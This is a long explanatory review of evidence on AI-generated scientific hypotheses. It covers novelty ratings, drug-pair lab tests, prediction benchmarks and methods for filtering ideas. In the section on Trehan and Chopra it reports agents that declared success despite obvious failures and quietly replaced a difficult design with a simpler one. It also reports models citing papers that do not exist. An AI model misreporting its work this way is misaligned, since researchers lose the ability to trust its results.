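The 4.7% figure for novel and plausible concepts is a share of all 360 in the sample, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of the highly novel ones. Among the highly novel concepts, about one in five was plausible. Both figures depend on the plausibility threshold. Raising it to 4.5 leaves only 6 novel and plausible concepts, or 7% of the novel ones.

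One of the 17, "Neural MIMO Networks", treats the many antennas of a wireless system like the layers of a neural network. One of the 64, "Quantum Entanglement Communication Codes", relies on quantum entanglement to correct transmission errors instantly. This is physically impossible, so the concept is false and not merely unsupported. The group of 64 mixes claims that existing evidence refutes with claims that the raters only found weak.

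These results suggest that not everything a model invents beyond established knowledge is nonsense, but that is a modest conclusion. The raters were also the paper's authors, who had a stake in finding good concepts, and nobody built or tested any of the concepts.

A random baseline would help more than additional ratings. A program could combine random terms from the same glossaries, a model could write up each combination in fluent prose, and independent engineers could rate the results alongside the originals. If 20% of the novel random combinations also passed as plausible, the models' choice of which terms to combine would have added nothing. The paper's main text includes no such baseline.

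The study does offer some evidence of structure. A language model classed 87% of a separate sample of 1,800 concepts as incremental changes to the original and 13% as radical changes. When the researchers raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes sampling more random, its concepts differed more from each other but were hardly any further from their starting points.

Yan and colleagues also had a language model rate plausibility, and its scores depended heavily on the question. When the prompt asked how the new concept could have evolved from the original, the average score was above 4.3 in every setting. When the prompt asked for problems with the same concepts, the averages were between 2.5 and 3.0. The mean of the two scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, accounting for about 36% of their variation. Scientists who ask a model only why an idea might work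 will probably get an overly favorable answer.

### Concepts that researchers later published

Ratings are opinions, so Yan and colleagues also checked whether a model could produce ideas that appeared in later papers.

1. They collected 20 concepts from papers published in 2024 or later, each combining communications with AI, and split each one into its two parent concepts.
2. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge cutoff is September 2021, every pairing of the 20 communications parents with the 20 AI parents. The model wrote one combined concept for each of the 400 pairs.
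3. For the 20 pairs that matched a real paper, GPT-4o compared the model's definition with the published one. It judged 17 of them, or 85%, to be consistent.

The 85% is less impressive than it sounds because the prompts already contained most of the answer. For example, one published concept uses liquid neural networks, which suit continuously changing signals, for beam tracking, which keeps a radio beam pointed at a moving receiver. A model that has to combine "liquid neural network" with "beam tracking" can hardly propose anything else. Some of the parents, such as Llama 2 and the Mamba architecture, didn't exist until 2023, so the prompts included part of the progress the model was supposed to anticipate.

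Two checks would show how meaningful the 85% is. The first is to replace the model with a template, "use [AI concept] to improve [communications concept]", and count how many of the 20 it recovers. The second is to have GPT-4o compare each published concept with combinations that share only one of its parents. If GPT-4o called a third of those combinations consistent too, the matches would mean much less.

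The experiment left out the harder part of the researchers' work, which was choosing which concepts to combine. Only 20 of the 400 pairs corresponded to the chosen papers, so a pair picked at random would be one of them 5% of the time. Plausibility would have been little help in picking them, because GPT-4o gave the other combinations an average of 3.23 out of 4, where 3 means moderately plausible with limited novelty. Yan and colleagues infer that many of these combinations would probably count as both novel and plausible, but by the scale's wording, a typical one isn't very novel. The simpler reading is that GPT-4o rates almost any pairing of these terms as reasonable.

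The human ratings are consistent with this. Combinations of communications and AI had the highest average plausibility of any group (4.38) and nearly the lowest novelty (2.53), so the recovery test used the field where reasonable but unsurprising ideas are easiest to produce. Publication also doesn't prove that a concept works.

### Drug pairs in the laboratory

Testing the ideas in the lab avoids the problem of ratings. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested GPT-4's drug pairs on breast cancer cells and non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs. As controls, it chose two pairs of cancer drugs expected to work and two pairs of unrelated drugs expected not to. Given a summary of the first results, it then proposed four new pairs.

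| Pairs tested | Number | Positive synergy score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposals | 12 | 5 | −4.84 to 4.83 |
| Cancer drugs (positive controls) | 2 | 1 | −2.59 and 1.02 |
| Unrelated drugs (negative controls) | 2 | 0 | −9.25 and −3.85 |
| New proposals after feedback | 4 | 3 | −2.49 to 1.81 |

Three of the first 12 pairs scored higher than both positive controls. This was a weak standard, because one pair of established cancer drugs did worse than most of GPT-4's proposals. The researchers concede that they might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

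A pair of drugs can also get a positive score without synergy in the usual sense, because the pair only has to do more than the stronger drug alone. Suppose one drug kills 40% of the cells and another, acting independently, kills 20% of the rest. Together they kill 52%, 12 percentage points more than the stronger drug, although neither made the other more effective. Pairing two drugs that each harm cancer cells will therefore often give a positive score.

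Of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's first proposals that weren't also controls, 12 were toxic to the cancer cells. But scientists had already studied many of them in cancer cell lines, so part of this success may be recall of earlier findings, even though the drug pairs were new to the cancer literature.

A laboratory would need two random baselines to separate these possibilities. Random pairs drawn from all approved drugs would show whether GPT-4 chose good drugs. Random pairs of the 19 drugs in its first list (171 are possible) would show whether it also paired them well. A list from a cancer pharmacologist would provide a third comparison. The paper's main text reports none of these comparisons.

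Even with a baseline, 12 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. Five successes out of 12 is 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 72%. If 30% of random pairs had positive scores, 12 random pairs would include five or more successes 28% of the time.

The second round had a better success rate, but GPT-4 had been told which drugs had preferentially harmed the cancer cells, and it built its new pairs from them. The researchers also allowed it to use cancer drugs from the controls. They retested three of the earlier pairs, and all three scores were positive again. However, one of these pairs, disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine, went from harming cancer cells more than healthy ones (3.51) to the opposite (−1.86), which gives an idea of how noisy the first measurements were. The researchers did not retest itraconazole and atenolol, the pair with the highest score in the first round.

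#### A wrong reason for the best result

GPT-4's explanation for that top pair was false. It proposed that atenolol would enhance itraconazole's disruption of cell membranes. Itraconazole disrupts the membranes of fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, a substance that mammalian cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no.

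The error fits the association account well. Itraconazole is an antifungal drug, so text about it must often mention its effect on fungal membranes. GPT-4 applied this mechanism to human cells even though it had the fact that contradicted it. Someone who knew how the drug is usually described could have predicted the mistake.

GPT-4's rationale for itraconazole and acarbose, a pair that scored −1.36, included the same false mechanism. Since the mechanism appeared with both the best result and a failure, it did not predict which pair would work.

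Other answers suggest that GPT-4 wasn't reasoning consistently about the cells. Its explanations for why the drugs would spare healthy cells merely negated its explanations for why they would harm cancer cells. In a final round, it recommended quinacrine with celecoxib, a pair that had already scored −2.21.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

Two other, more elaborate systems have also produced hypotheses that survived laboratory tests. Nature published papers about both systems on 19 May 2026. Each system consists of several agents, which are language models that plan and carry out steps towards a goal.

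Nature Asia reports that Co-Scientist, which uses Google's Gemini 2.0 model, proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and that these drugs showed potential benefits in cell lines. Co-Scientist's developers at Google note that the drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical tests.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a test in which Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for three existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two more himself and tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of his drugs showed a benefit. Two of Co-Scientist's three did, according to Bishop (2026), in *AI Identifies Cancer Drug Vorinostat for Liver Fibrosis Treatment*.

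With so few drugs, luck could easily explain the difference. If two of the five drugs work, and who picked them makes no difference, there is a 30% chance that both are among the system's three. Peltz also chose his two for their prominence in the fibrosis literature, which may not be how he would choose drugs for his own research. The result is encouraging, but it isn't a fair comparison of a model with an expert.

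*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, as combining hypothesis generation, experimental strategy and data analysis in a single workflow. Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages eyesight. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two hits, KL001 and ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use whose effect the team confirmed in laboratory tests outside the body.

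The team stated that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ripasudil's class of drugs for this disease before. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people online replied that the idea was obvious in retrospect. It is hard to judge this in hindsight, because a correct idea usually looks more obvious once someone has confirmed it. To check whether the idea was obvious, specialists would have had to list their own candidates before seeing Robin's. Running randomly chosen approved drugs through the same test would then show how often a drug succeeds without a hypothesis behind it.

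Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses in both papers largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Such claims are easy to test in cells, but successes with them are weaker evidence about broader theories of a disease. The successes also don't show that a chat model's unsupported ideas are right, because both systems did much more than write down their first idea.

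### Predicting what an experiment will show

Predicting what a test will show helps in choosing a hypothesis worth testing. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models make such predictions, using 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described an experiment's set-up and measurements and asked for the outcome. The experiments came from studies published after March 2025, and the researchers turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the results.

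The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, compared with about 20% for experts answering questions in their own subfields. Guessing would do better than it might seem. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the set and had three or four options, so random answers to those alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%. The weakest models barely beat that. (Scores on BrainBench were much higher, but it offered only two choices.)

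Experts were much better than models at recognising which of their own predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment to about 80% on outcomes they thought were highly predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time, whatever their stated confidence. A laboratory that tested a model's ten most confident predictions would therefore expect about two to be correct, the same as if it had picked ten at random.

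The models were also more accurate on questions whose outcomes experts rated as more predictable. Their errors are therefore structured by the definition used here, because a specialist can judge from the question, to some extent, how likely a model is to fail. Scientists could use such judgements to filter a model's predictions, but the filter would favour experiments whose outcomes follow from established principles, which laboratories have the least need to run.

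Background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while facts the models generated themselves usually lowered it. If the same holds for hypotheses, asking a model to set out the relevant science before it proposes one could make the hypothesis worse.

A language model that classified the mistakes labeled 54% of wrong answers as containing fabricated information, averaged across the models tested. This figure covers only wrong answers, so we can't use it to compare how often answers with and without fabrications are wrong. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and later models may score higher.

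### Ideas that get worse when someone tries them

A promising idea may have flaws that appear only when someone carries it out. In a 2024 study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the model or an expert to carry out. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

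Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the experts' ideas now scored higher. This is the best evidence here that ideas can look better than they turn out to be, because it follows the same ideas from proposal to result and includes a human comparison. The final scores are still reviewers' judgements, but the reviewers could now see experimental results. The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned a single field, so the drop might be larger or smaller for a newer model proposing drug targets.

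A failure is harder to learn from when language models also carry out the work. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) set up six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn machine-learning ideas into research papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and ran the experiments. Trehan and Chopra started from more than 135 published papers and narrowed the agents' ideas to four, with advice from the researchers whose papers the ideas drew on.

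Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper examined whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Its main contribution was a negative result that identified a reproducible way the method fails.

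Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring problems:

- The models defaulted to familiar tools and data formats from their training data, even when the instructions specified others.
- They replaced difficult designs with simpler ones, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift.
- They lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks.
- They declared success despite obvious failures.
- They lacked knowledge of the specialised field.
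- They showed poor judgement in designing experiments.

The preference for familiar tools resembles knowledge overshadowing, but implementation drift matters more for judging ideas. One plan called for a program that would learn to simulate an environment and plan within it at the same time. When the training run hit its time limits with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent decided to rewrite the program around a simpler standard method. No result from the new program would have been evidence for or against the original idea. Combined with the tendency to declare success, this drift could produce a convincing report that a hypothesis was confirmed when it had never been tested.

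Three failures in four attempts do not establish how often such ideas are wrong. People stopped most of the failing experiments, and no graduate students worked on the same four ideas for comparison, so it is unknown how many a competent human would have rescued.

### Was the idea new?

A model's proposal can also turn out right because someone has already had the idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work behind 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without acknowledging it. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases.

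Copying can inflate the measured success rate as well as misassign credit. If 12 of 50 proposals repeat published methods that work, a test of all 50 will find a success rate of at least 24%, even if every original proposal fails. Any study that counts correct ideas therefore needs to search thoroughly for earlier versions, preferably with the help of specialists, since a paraphrase may share few words with its source.

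Even a thorough search can't find unpublished work, which complicates a recent dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 to examine further. One agent found a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for this type of enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

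Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said they had shared key findings with Claude in the process, and he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. It also said it knew of no published description of the system.

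NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It also reports that the enzyme was already known, so Anthropic claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Outsiders can't check whether the unpublished findings reached Claude, because its training data isn't public.

If Claude found the pattern without any trace of Mestre's work, two independent searches produced the same result, which makes it more likely that the pattern matters biologically. If his notes reached the model, the agreement between the two groups adds no independent support.

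The discovery also doesn't establish a hit rate. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to do the same search, but that estimate only concerns speed. To compare accuracy, a specialist would have to choose 20 candidates from the same 200,000 genes, and a laboratory would have to study both sets, along with 20 genes picked at random.

The claim with the greatest practical value is also unresolved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspects the system could represent a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, as saying that the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing. Other biologists can check the sequences for the DNA repeats, but no one yet knows what the system does, so its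 use for gene editing is an unsupported hypothesis.

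## Which checks make a model's hypothesis more trustworthy?

Only experiments can show what an enzyme system does, but no laboratory can test every idea a model produces. Scientists need easier checks to decide which ideas to test. They can compare an idea's supporting claims with the literature, use another model to evaluate the idea, or measure the probability a model assigns to the idea's wording.

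Most of the experiments below used hypotheses, although several gave the models a fixed set of answers to choose from.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas and 5% of them are true. A check passes 80% of the true ideas and 40% of the false ones. That leaves 40 true ideas and 380 false ones, so 9.5% of the ideas that pass are true.

A second check with the same pass rates raises this to 17.4% if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it makes exactly the same errors, it passes the same 420 ideas and adds nothing. Real checks probably fall in between. The table includes one such case, in which the second check passes 90% of the remaining true ideas and 70% of the remaining false ones. The last row shows a single strict check that passes 80% of true ideas but only 5% of false ones.

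| Checks applied | True ideas left | False ideas left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| One | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |
| Two with the same errors | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |
| Two with partly shared errors | 36 | 266 | 11.9% |
| Two with independent errors | 32 | 152 | 17.4% |
| One strict check | 40 | about 48 | 45.7% |

If a check passes a share $s$ of true ideas and a share $f$ of false ones, then

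$$\text{odds after the check} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

The first, lenient check doubles the odds that a hypothesis is true, from 1:19 to 2:19. The strict check multiplies the odds by 16. Four independent lenient checks would do the same, but they would discard more than half of the true hypotheses, while the strict check discards a fifth.

All these rates are invented, but they show that a check is more useful when it rejects more false ideas and when its errors differ from those of earlier checks. Asking the same model again is a poor way to catch errors that it repeats on every run. A different model may work better, but models often give the same wrong answers.

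### Checking a rationale claim by claim

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the evidence behind a hypothesis helps predict if it is right. Its benchmark, TruthHypo, is built from biological relations that researchers reported after the models' training data ended.

1. They took relations between chemicals, genes and diseases from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph (a database of things and the links between them) drawn from biomedical papers.
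2. They separated relations in papers from before 2023 from those in papers from 2024 onwards. They dropped any later relation whose pair already appeared in the earlier set, and kept only those that several articles reported.
3. They added pairs with no recorded relation. This gave 2,024 test cases: 1,209 on chemicals and genes, 547 on pairs of genes, and 268 on diseases and genes.
4. A model saw each pair and proposed a positive relation, a negative relation or none.

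Always giving the most common answer for each kind of pair would be right 41% of the time. GPT-4o was right 61.8% of the time from memory, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right 43.2% of the time. When the prompt included pre-2023 papers and the earlier part of the graph, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 67.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell to 39.6%.

The answer key labels a third of the cases "no relation" only because the database records none, so a model that correctly predicted an undiscovered relation would lose a point. Neither set includes papers from 2023, so some of the "new" relations may have first appeared that year, in time for the models to learn them.

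The second tool, KnowHD, measures groundedness, the share of a hypothesis's component claims that a chosen body of evidence supports.

1. A language model splits the hypothesis and its rationale into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a program searches pre-2023 papers by keyword and looks up links in the graph between the things the claim names.
3. A language model judges whether this material fully supports the claim.

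If $C(h)$ is the set of claims in hypothesis $h$, then

$$\text{groundedness}(h) = \frac{1}{|C(h)|}\sum_{p \in C(h)} \mathbb{1}[\text{context}(p) \models p]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the retrieved material supports claim $p$ and 0 if it doesn't. A hypothesis with four of its five claims supported scores 80%.

Groundedness predicted accuracy. With both sources in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right on 60.96% of all the chemical–gene cases, but on 72.77% of those with groundedness above 80%. Keeping only those cases multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.7. The same factor would raise the share of true ideas in a set from 5% to 8.3%. However, nobody has shown that it applies to such ideas, which are much harder to get right than a choice among three answers.

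Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini generate five hypotheses for each case and kept the one with the highest groundedness. When the model worked from memory, this method was right 59.83% of the time, compared with 61.86% for taking the majority answer of several attempts. With papers and the graph in the prompt, choosing by groundedness was right 63.44% of the time, more often than majority voting.

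#### Better-supported rationales, no better answers

Other figures in the same study show that groundedness can rise without any gain in accuracy. The table compares GPT-4o-mini using only its trained knowledge with the same model given relevant papers. KnowHD used papers and the graph to score the rationales.

| Cases | Groundedness, from memory | Groundedness, with papers | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, with papers |
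|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 74.5% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 59.8% |
| Disease and gene | 78.9% | 85.3% | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| Gene and gene | 76.2% | 84.5% | 53.0% | 51.2% |

Groundedness rose for all three kinds of pair, and accuracy fell. Groundedness probably rose because the papers in the prompt came from the same collection, through the same kind of keyword search, as the papers KnowHD used to check the rationale. A model that repeats the papers in its prompt will pass such a check whether or not its conclusion follows. Groundedness therefore seems more useful for comparing ideas from the same set-up than for comparing set-ups.

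The score also depends on what evidence the checker has. The chemical–gene rationales written from memory scored 44.8% when checked against the graph alone, 67.3% against papers alone, and 74.5% against both. Some claims judged "unsupported" using one source were evidently just not covered by that source.

#### Open-ended ideas

TruthHypo gives the model both ends of a relation, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses what to connect. In a more open test, Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini background passages from biomedical research and had it write five free-form hypotheses for each. They paired the most and least grounded hypotheses when their groundedness scores were far enough apart, which gave 54 pairs. When two experts picked the hypothesis in each pair that seemed more likely to be true, they chose the better-grounded one 59% of the time.

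The study reports that the experts' preference for the grounded hypotheses was statistically significant ($p = 0.027$), but it appears to have treated the shares for the two groups as separate samples, even though choosing one hypothesis always means rejecting the other. If each pair counts once, the experts chose the grounded hypothesis in 32 of 54 pairs (59%), and experts with no real preference would choose it at least that often about 11% of the time. The experts also judged only which hypothesis seemed true, so the 2,024 cases, whose answers came from later papers, are better evidence.

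#### What the filter rejects

A claim that nobody has published can't be grounded. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis might have passed KnowHD, since only its conclusion was new. An idea that depends on an undiscovered mechanism would score lower. If three of its five claims are new, it scores at most 40%, even if all five are true. Choosing the most grounded of five ideas will therefore tend to favor the most familiar one.

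Adding textbook facts to a hypothesis raises the share of its claims that are supported without making the idea any better. A hypothesis with two supported claims out of five scores 40%, and adding five textbook facts raises its score to 70%.

A scientist can avoid both problems by checking each claim instead of the average. Claims offered as established facts should have support. The new step should be labelled a conjecture, and a lack of support shouldn't count against it.

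The models in this study date from 2024 and have since been superseded, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. *BioDisco* (2025), a later multi-agent system, reports high precision and recall on TruthHypo. But it may have had access to some of the answers, because its date cutoff for that test was December 2024 and TruthHypo's new relations come from papers published from 2024 onwards.

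### Asking a model for a verdict

Another approach is to ask a language model whether a hypothesis is true. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 causal hypotheses from a study of repeat emergency visits by people with diabetes. One hypothesis was that poor circulation in the veins causes chronic foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of them supported and six unsupported. If a model classified a hypothesis as supported, it had to give the three best papers, with links, abstracts and quotations.

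Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses. But each of the eight rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones, a specificity of 0.17 to 0.50. Five of the models were right on 12 of the 17 hypotheses, one more than they would have got by answering "yes" every time.

If 5% of ideas were true and these rates held, a model that accepted every true idea and five sixths of the false ones would raise the share of true ideas among those it accepted to only 5.9%. Llama-4-Maverick, the best of the eight models, accepted all the true hypotheses and half of the false ones. That would raise the share to 9.5%, the same as the lenient check above. All these estimates are rough because they rest on only six unsupported hypotheses.

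The papers the models cited as evidence were less reliable than their verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues report that 11% to 58% of the cited papers exist, depending on the model, but their own counts show that none of Mistral's 46 were real. Across all eight models, 103 of 369 cited papers existed and 67 supported the hypothesis. Checking only the verdicts would not have revealed this problem, because Mistral was right as often as Gemini Pro, and 58% of Gemini Pro's papers were real. Requiring three papers may have encouraged fabrication, and newer versions of these models may do better.

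#### Agreement with other judges

Researchers often validate a model judge by showing that it agrees with another judge. In *HypoKG* (2026), two models scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses on a 25-point scale, and their totals correlated at 0.776. The models agreed most on whether an experiment could test a hypothesis and least on whether its claims were in proportion to the evidence, which matters more for detecting hallucinations.

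*Before the Action* (2026) found that replacing one model judge with another produced almost the same ranking of the systems being tested. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities, but both judges could still favor fluent or familiar ideas. Bao and colleagues make the same objection to automated evaluation in general, arguing that agreement between models reflects shared prior beliefs more than shared standards.

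Agreement with people is better evidence, and some model judges agree with people reasonably well. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the model judge agreed with 68% of 50 expert judgements on ten pairs of machine-written research reports, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that model judges agreed with annotators about 77% of the time on which proposal would have more impact and 72% on which was more original.

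Training can also help. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses. In 67% of the pairs of biology hypotheses it hadn't seen, the model picked the one the scientist thought more probable. The best general-purpose reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) were close to chance. But a model trained on those ratings will probably also learn the scientists' preference for ideas that resemble their own.

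None of these comparisons tested whether the hypotheses were true. They show that a model's judgment can substitute for an expert's first impression, which may be useful for sorting many ideas but shouldn't count as confirmation of any of them.

#### Using probabilities instead of opinions

A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated verdict doesn't. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used 1,323 published papers, each with 16 candidate hypotheses. One was the hypothesis in the paper, and the other 15 were plausible alternatives. For each candidate with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they calculated

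$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{background, question, earlier tokens})$$

and chose the candidate with the lowest score, meaning the one whose wording the model found most predictable. A second version used the model's raw token scores (logits) before their conversion into probabilities.

Averaged over seven open models and both versions, this method ranked the published hypothesis first 33.0% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. GPT-5, which saw all 16 candidates and had to rank its top five, ranked it first 16.6% of the time. The best of the 14 combinations of model and version reached 53.1%, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results, so that figure probably overstates how well the method would do on new papers.

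That combination used Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, which probably doesn't know more science than the others. Rajwal and colleagues point out that experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may simply read better than the alternatives. One person could rewrite all 16 in the same style to test whether the advantage remains. Rajwal and colleagues also tried only one prompt and one commercial model, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

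The experiment doesn't test truth directly either. The 15 alternatives counted as wrong because the paper didn't propose them, and some could still be true. Predictable wording is also a doubtful standard for new ideas, since a surprising discovery is often hard to predict from the background.

#### Adding critics

Some systems check ideas as they generate them. In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) tested a system in which one model speculates, a second uses web search to criticise its ideas, and a third condenses the criticism for the next round. After eight rounds, an evaluator rates the surviving hypotheses.

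The critic could improve an idea. For desalination, a single prompt produced a proposal to pump seawater with magnetic fields, which moves the water without removing the salt. The full system proposed trapping the water in crystals that exclude salt, though nobody tested either proposal.

Overall, the full system did no better than a simpler one in which a model revises its own answer. The main measure of quality was the share of hypotheses that were specific, feasible, logically possible and not duplicates. This share was 44% for the full system, 66% for self-revision and 41% for a single prompt.

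The 180 runs behind these percentages covered only three separate blocks, two from one desalination problem run with different random seeds and one from a problem about deadlock in parliament. The model that served as the critic also scored feasibility. If it mistook an infeasible process for a feasible one, the idea would pass both checks, as in the table row where two checks make the same errors.

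### Can the workflow be reliable if the model isn't?

Rathkopf argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from a model that hallucinates, as long as the surrounding workflow catches its errors or limits the damage they do. If so, the reliability of the whole process matters, not how often the model errs.

AlphaFold 3 may predict a compact structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Its developers reduced this error by adding training examples that show such regions as loose strands. This did not eliminate the problem, so the system also generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking uses a component trained to predict errors, a penalty for overlapping atoms, and a bonus for structures that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as shapeless regions usually do. The chosen structure comes with a confidence score for each part, and the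 developers checked on separate proteins that low scores identify shapeless regions.

Rathkopf's other case, SEEDS, uses an AI model to generate hundreds of weather forecasts from a few conventional ones. Some may be physically impossible, and nobody can screen for every inconsistency. But a typical set has 512 forecasts, so one bad forecast hardly changes the estimated chance of rain. The developers also compared the resulting probabilities with past weather. Rathkopf notes that a large set protects the estimate only if bad forecasts are neither too common nor too correlated. Voting among language models depends on the same condition and often fails to meet it.

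Rathkopf considers an objection based on work by the philosopher Eamon Duede, who regards AI in science as a tool for discovery, not for justifying beliefs. On this view, it doesn't matter how reliably a model produces hypotheses, because scientists use experiments to decide which ones to believe. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification overlap in practice, and that filtering out errors makes the whole process of forming beliefs more reliable.

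The objection is stronger for a chat model's hypotheses than for AlphaFold's structures, because biologists often use a predicted structure without first determining it experimentally, while few would treat an untested drug combination as established. But filters can still reduce the number of experiments needed for each discovery. In the example with 5% true ideas, a laboratory would run 20 experiments per true idea with no filter and fewer than six with two independent checks, although the checks would also discard 18 of the 50 true ideas.

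Rathkopf himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a workflow like AlphaFold's requires mature knowledge of the thing under study. Chemists know that two atoms can't occupy the same space, so a program can reject any structure in which they do. There may be no comparable rule for testing a hypothesis about an obscure protein's role in a disease. Language models' hypotheses are therefore likely to be hardest to check in the areas where new ones would be most welcome.

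### Experiments and proofs

A mistake in the literature can affect the model, the judge and the papers they consult, so checks against text can all miss it. An experiment is a largely independent check, because a popular misconception about a protein won't change how cells respond to a drug. Experiments can still go wrong through contamination, a faulty instrument or chance, but those errors are largely unrelated to mistakes in the literature.

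Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of chance but not of flaws in its design. If a drug pair kills one line of cancer cells because of a mutation found only in that line, ten repetitions will give the same misleading result. Testing a second cell line or using a different kind of measurement would be more informative than further repetitions, because a second check is more useful when it isn't subject to the same errors as the first.

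Mathematics allows a stricter test with proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the argument sounds, and an invented lemma fails because the program can't find or derive it. The check is so strict that the reliability of the model that wrote the proof hardly matters.

However, a formal proof establishes only the statement as written. Suppose a model proves that a certain drug schedule prevents resistance in a set of equations for tumour growth. The proof is conclusive for the equations, but observations or experiments are needed to test whether tumours follow them. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the scientist intended, because a mistake in a definition can make a theorem true but irrelevant.

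### What to check first

Most research proposals allow no such proof, so they need other checks. It makes sense to check the sources first, then the mechanism, and then the prediction, because each stage takes longer than the last, from minutes to look up a paper to weeks or months for an experiment. Each stage can also change what the next one needs to cover.

Checking a reference means confirming that the paper exists and then reading it to see whether it supports the claim. The second step also matters because 36 of the 103 real papers in the medical test did not support the hypothesis.

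The next step is to check the mechanism by splitting the rationale into claims and marking each one as a reported fact or a conjecture. The reported facts need to be true in the system the hypothesis is about. GPT-4's explanation for itraconazole would have failed this check because it is true in fungi but not in human cells. A false mechanism, like an invented source, lowers a hypothesis's priority but doesn't refute it.

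Before running the experiment, the scientist should write down which result would count against the hypothesis. Otherwise, a model asked to interpret the data can probably find an interpretation that supports the hypothesis. The experiment should also include a comparison group, such as random drug pairs or a specialist's list, tested in the same way by people who don't know which ideas came from the model.
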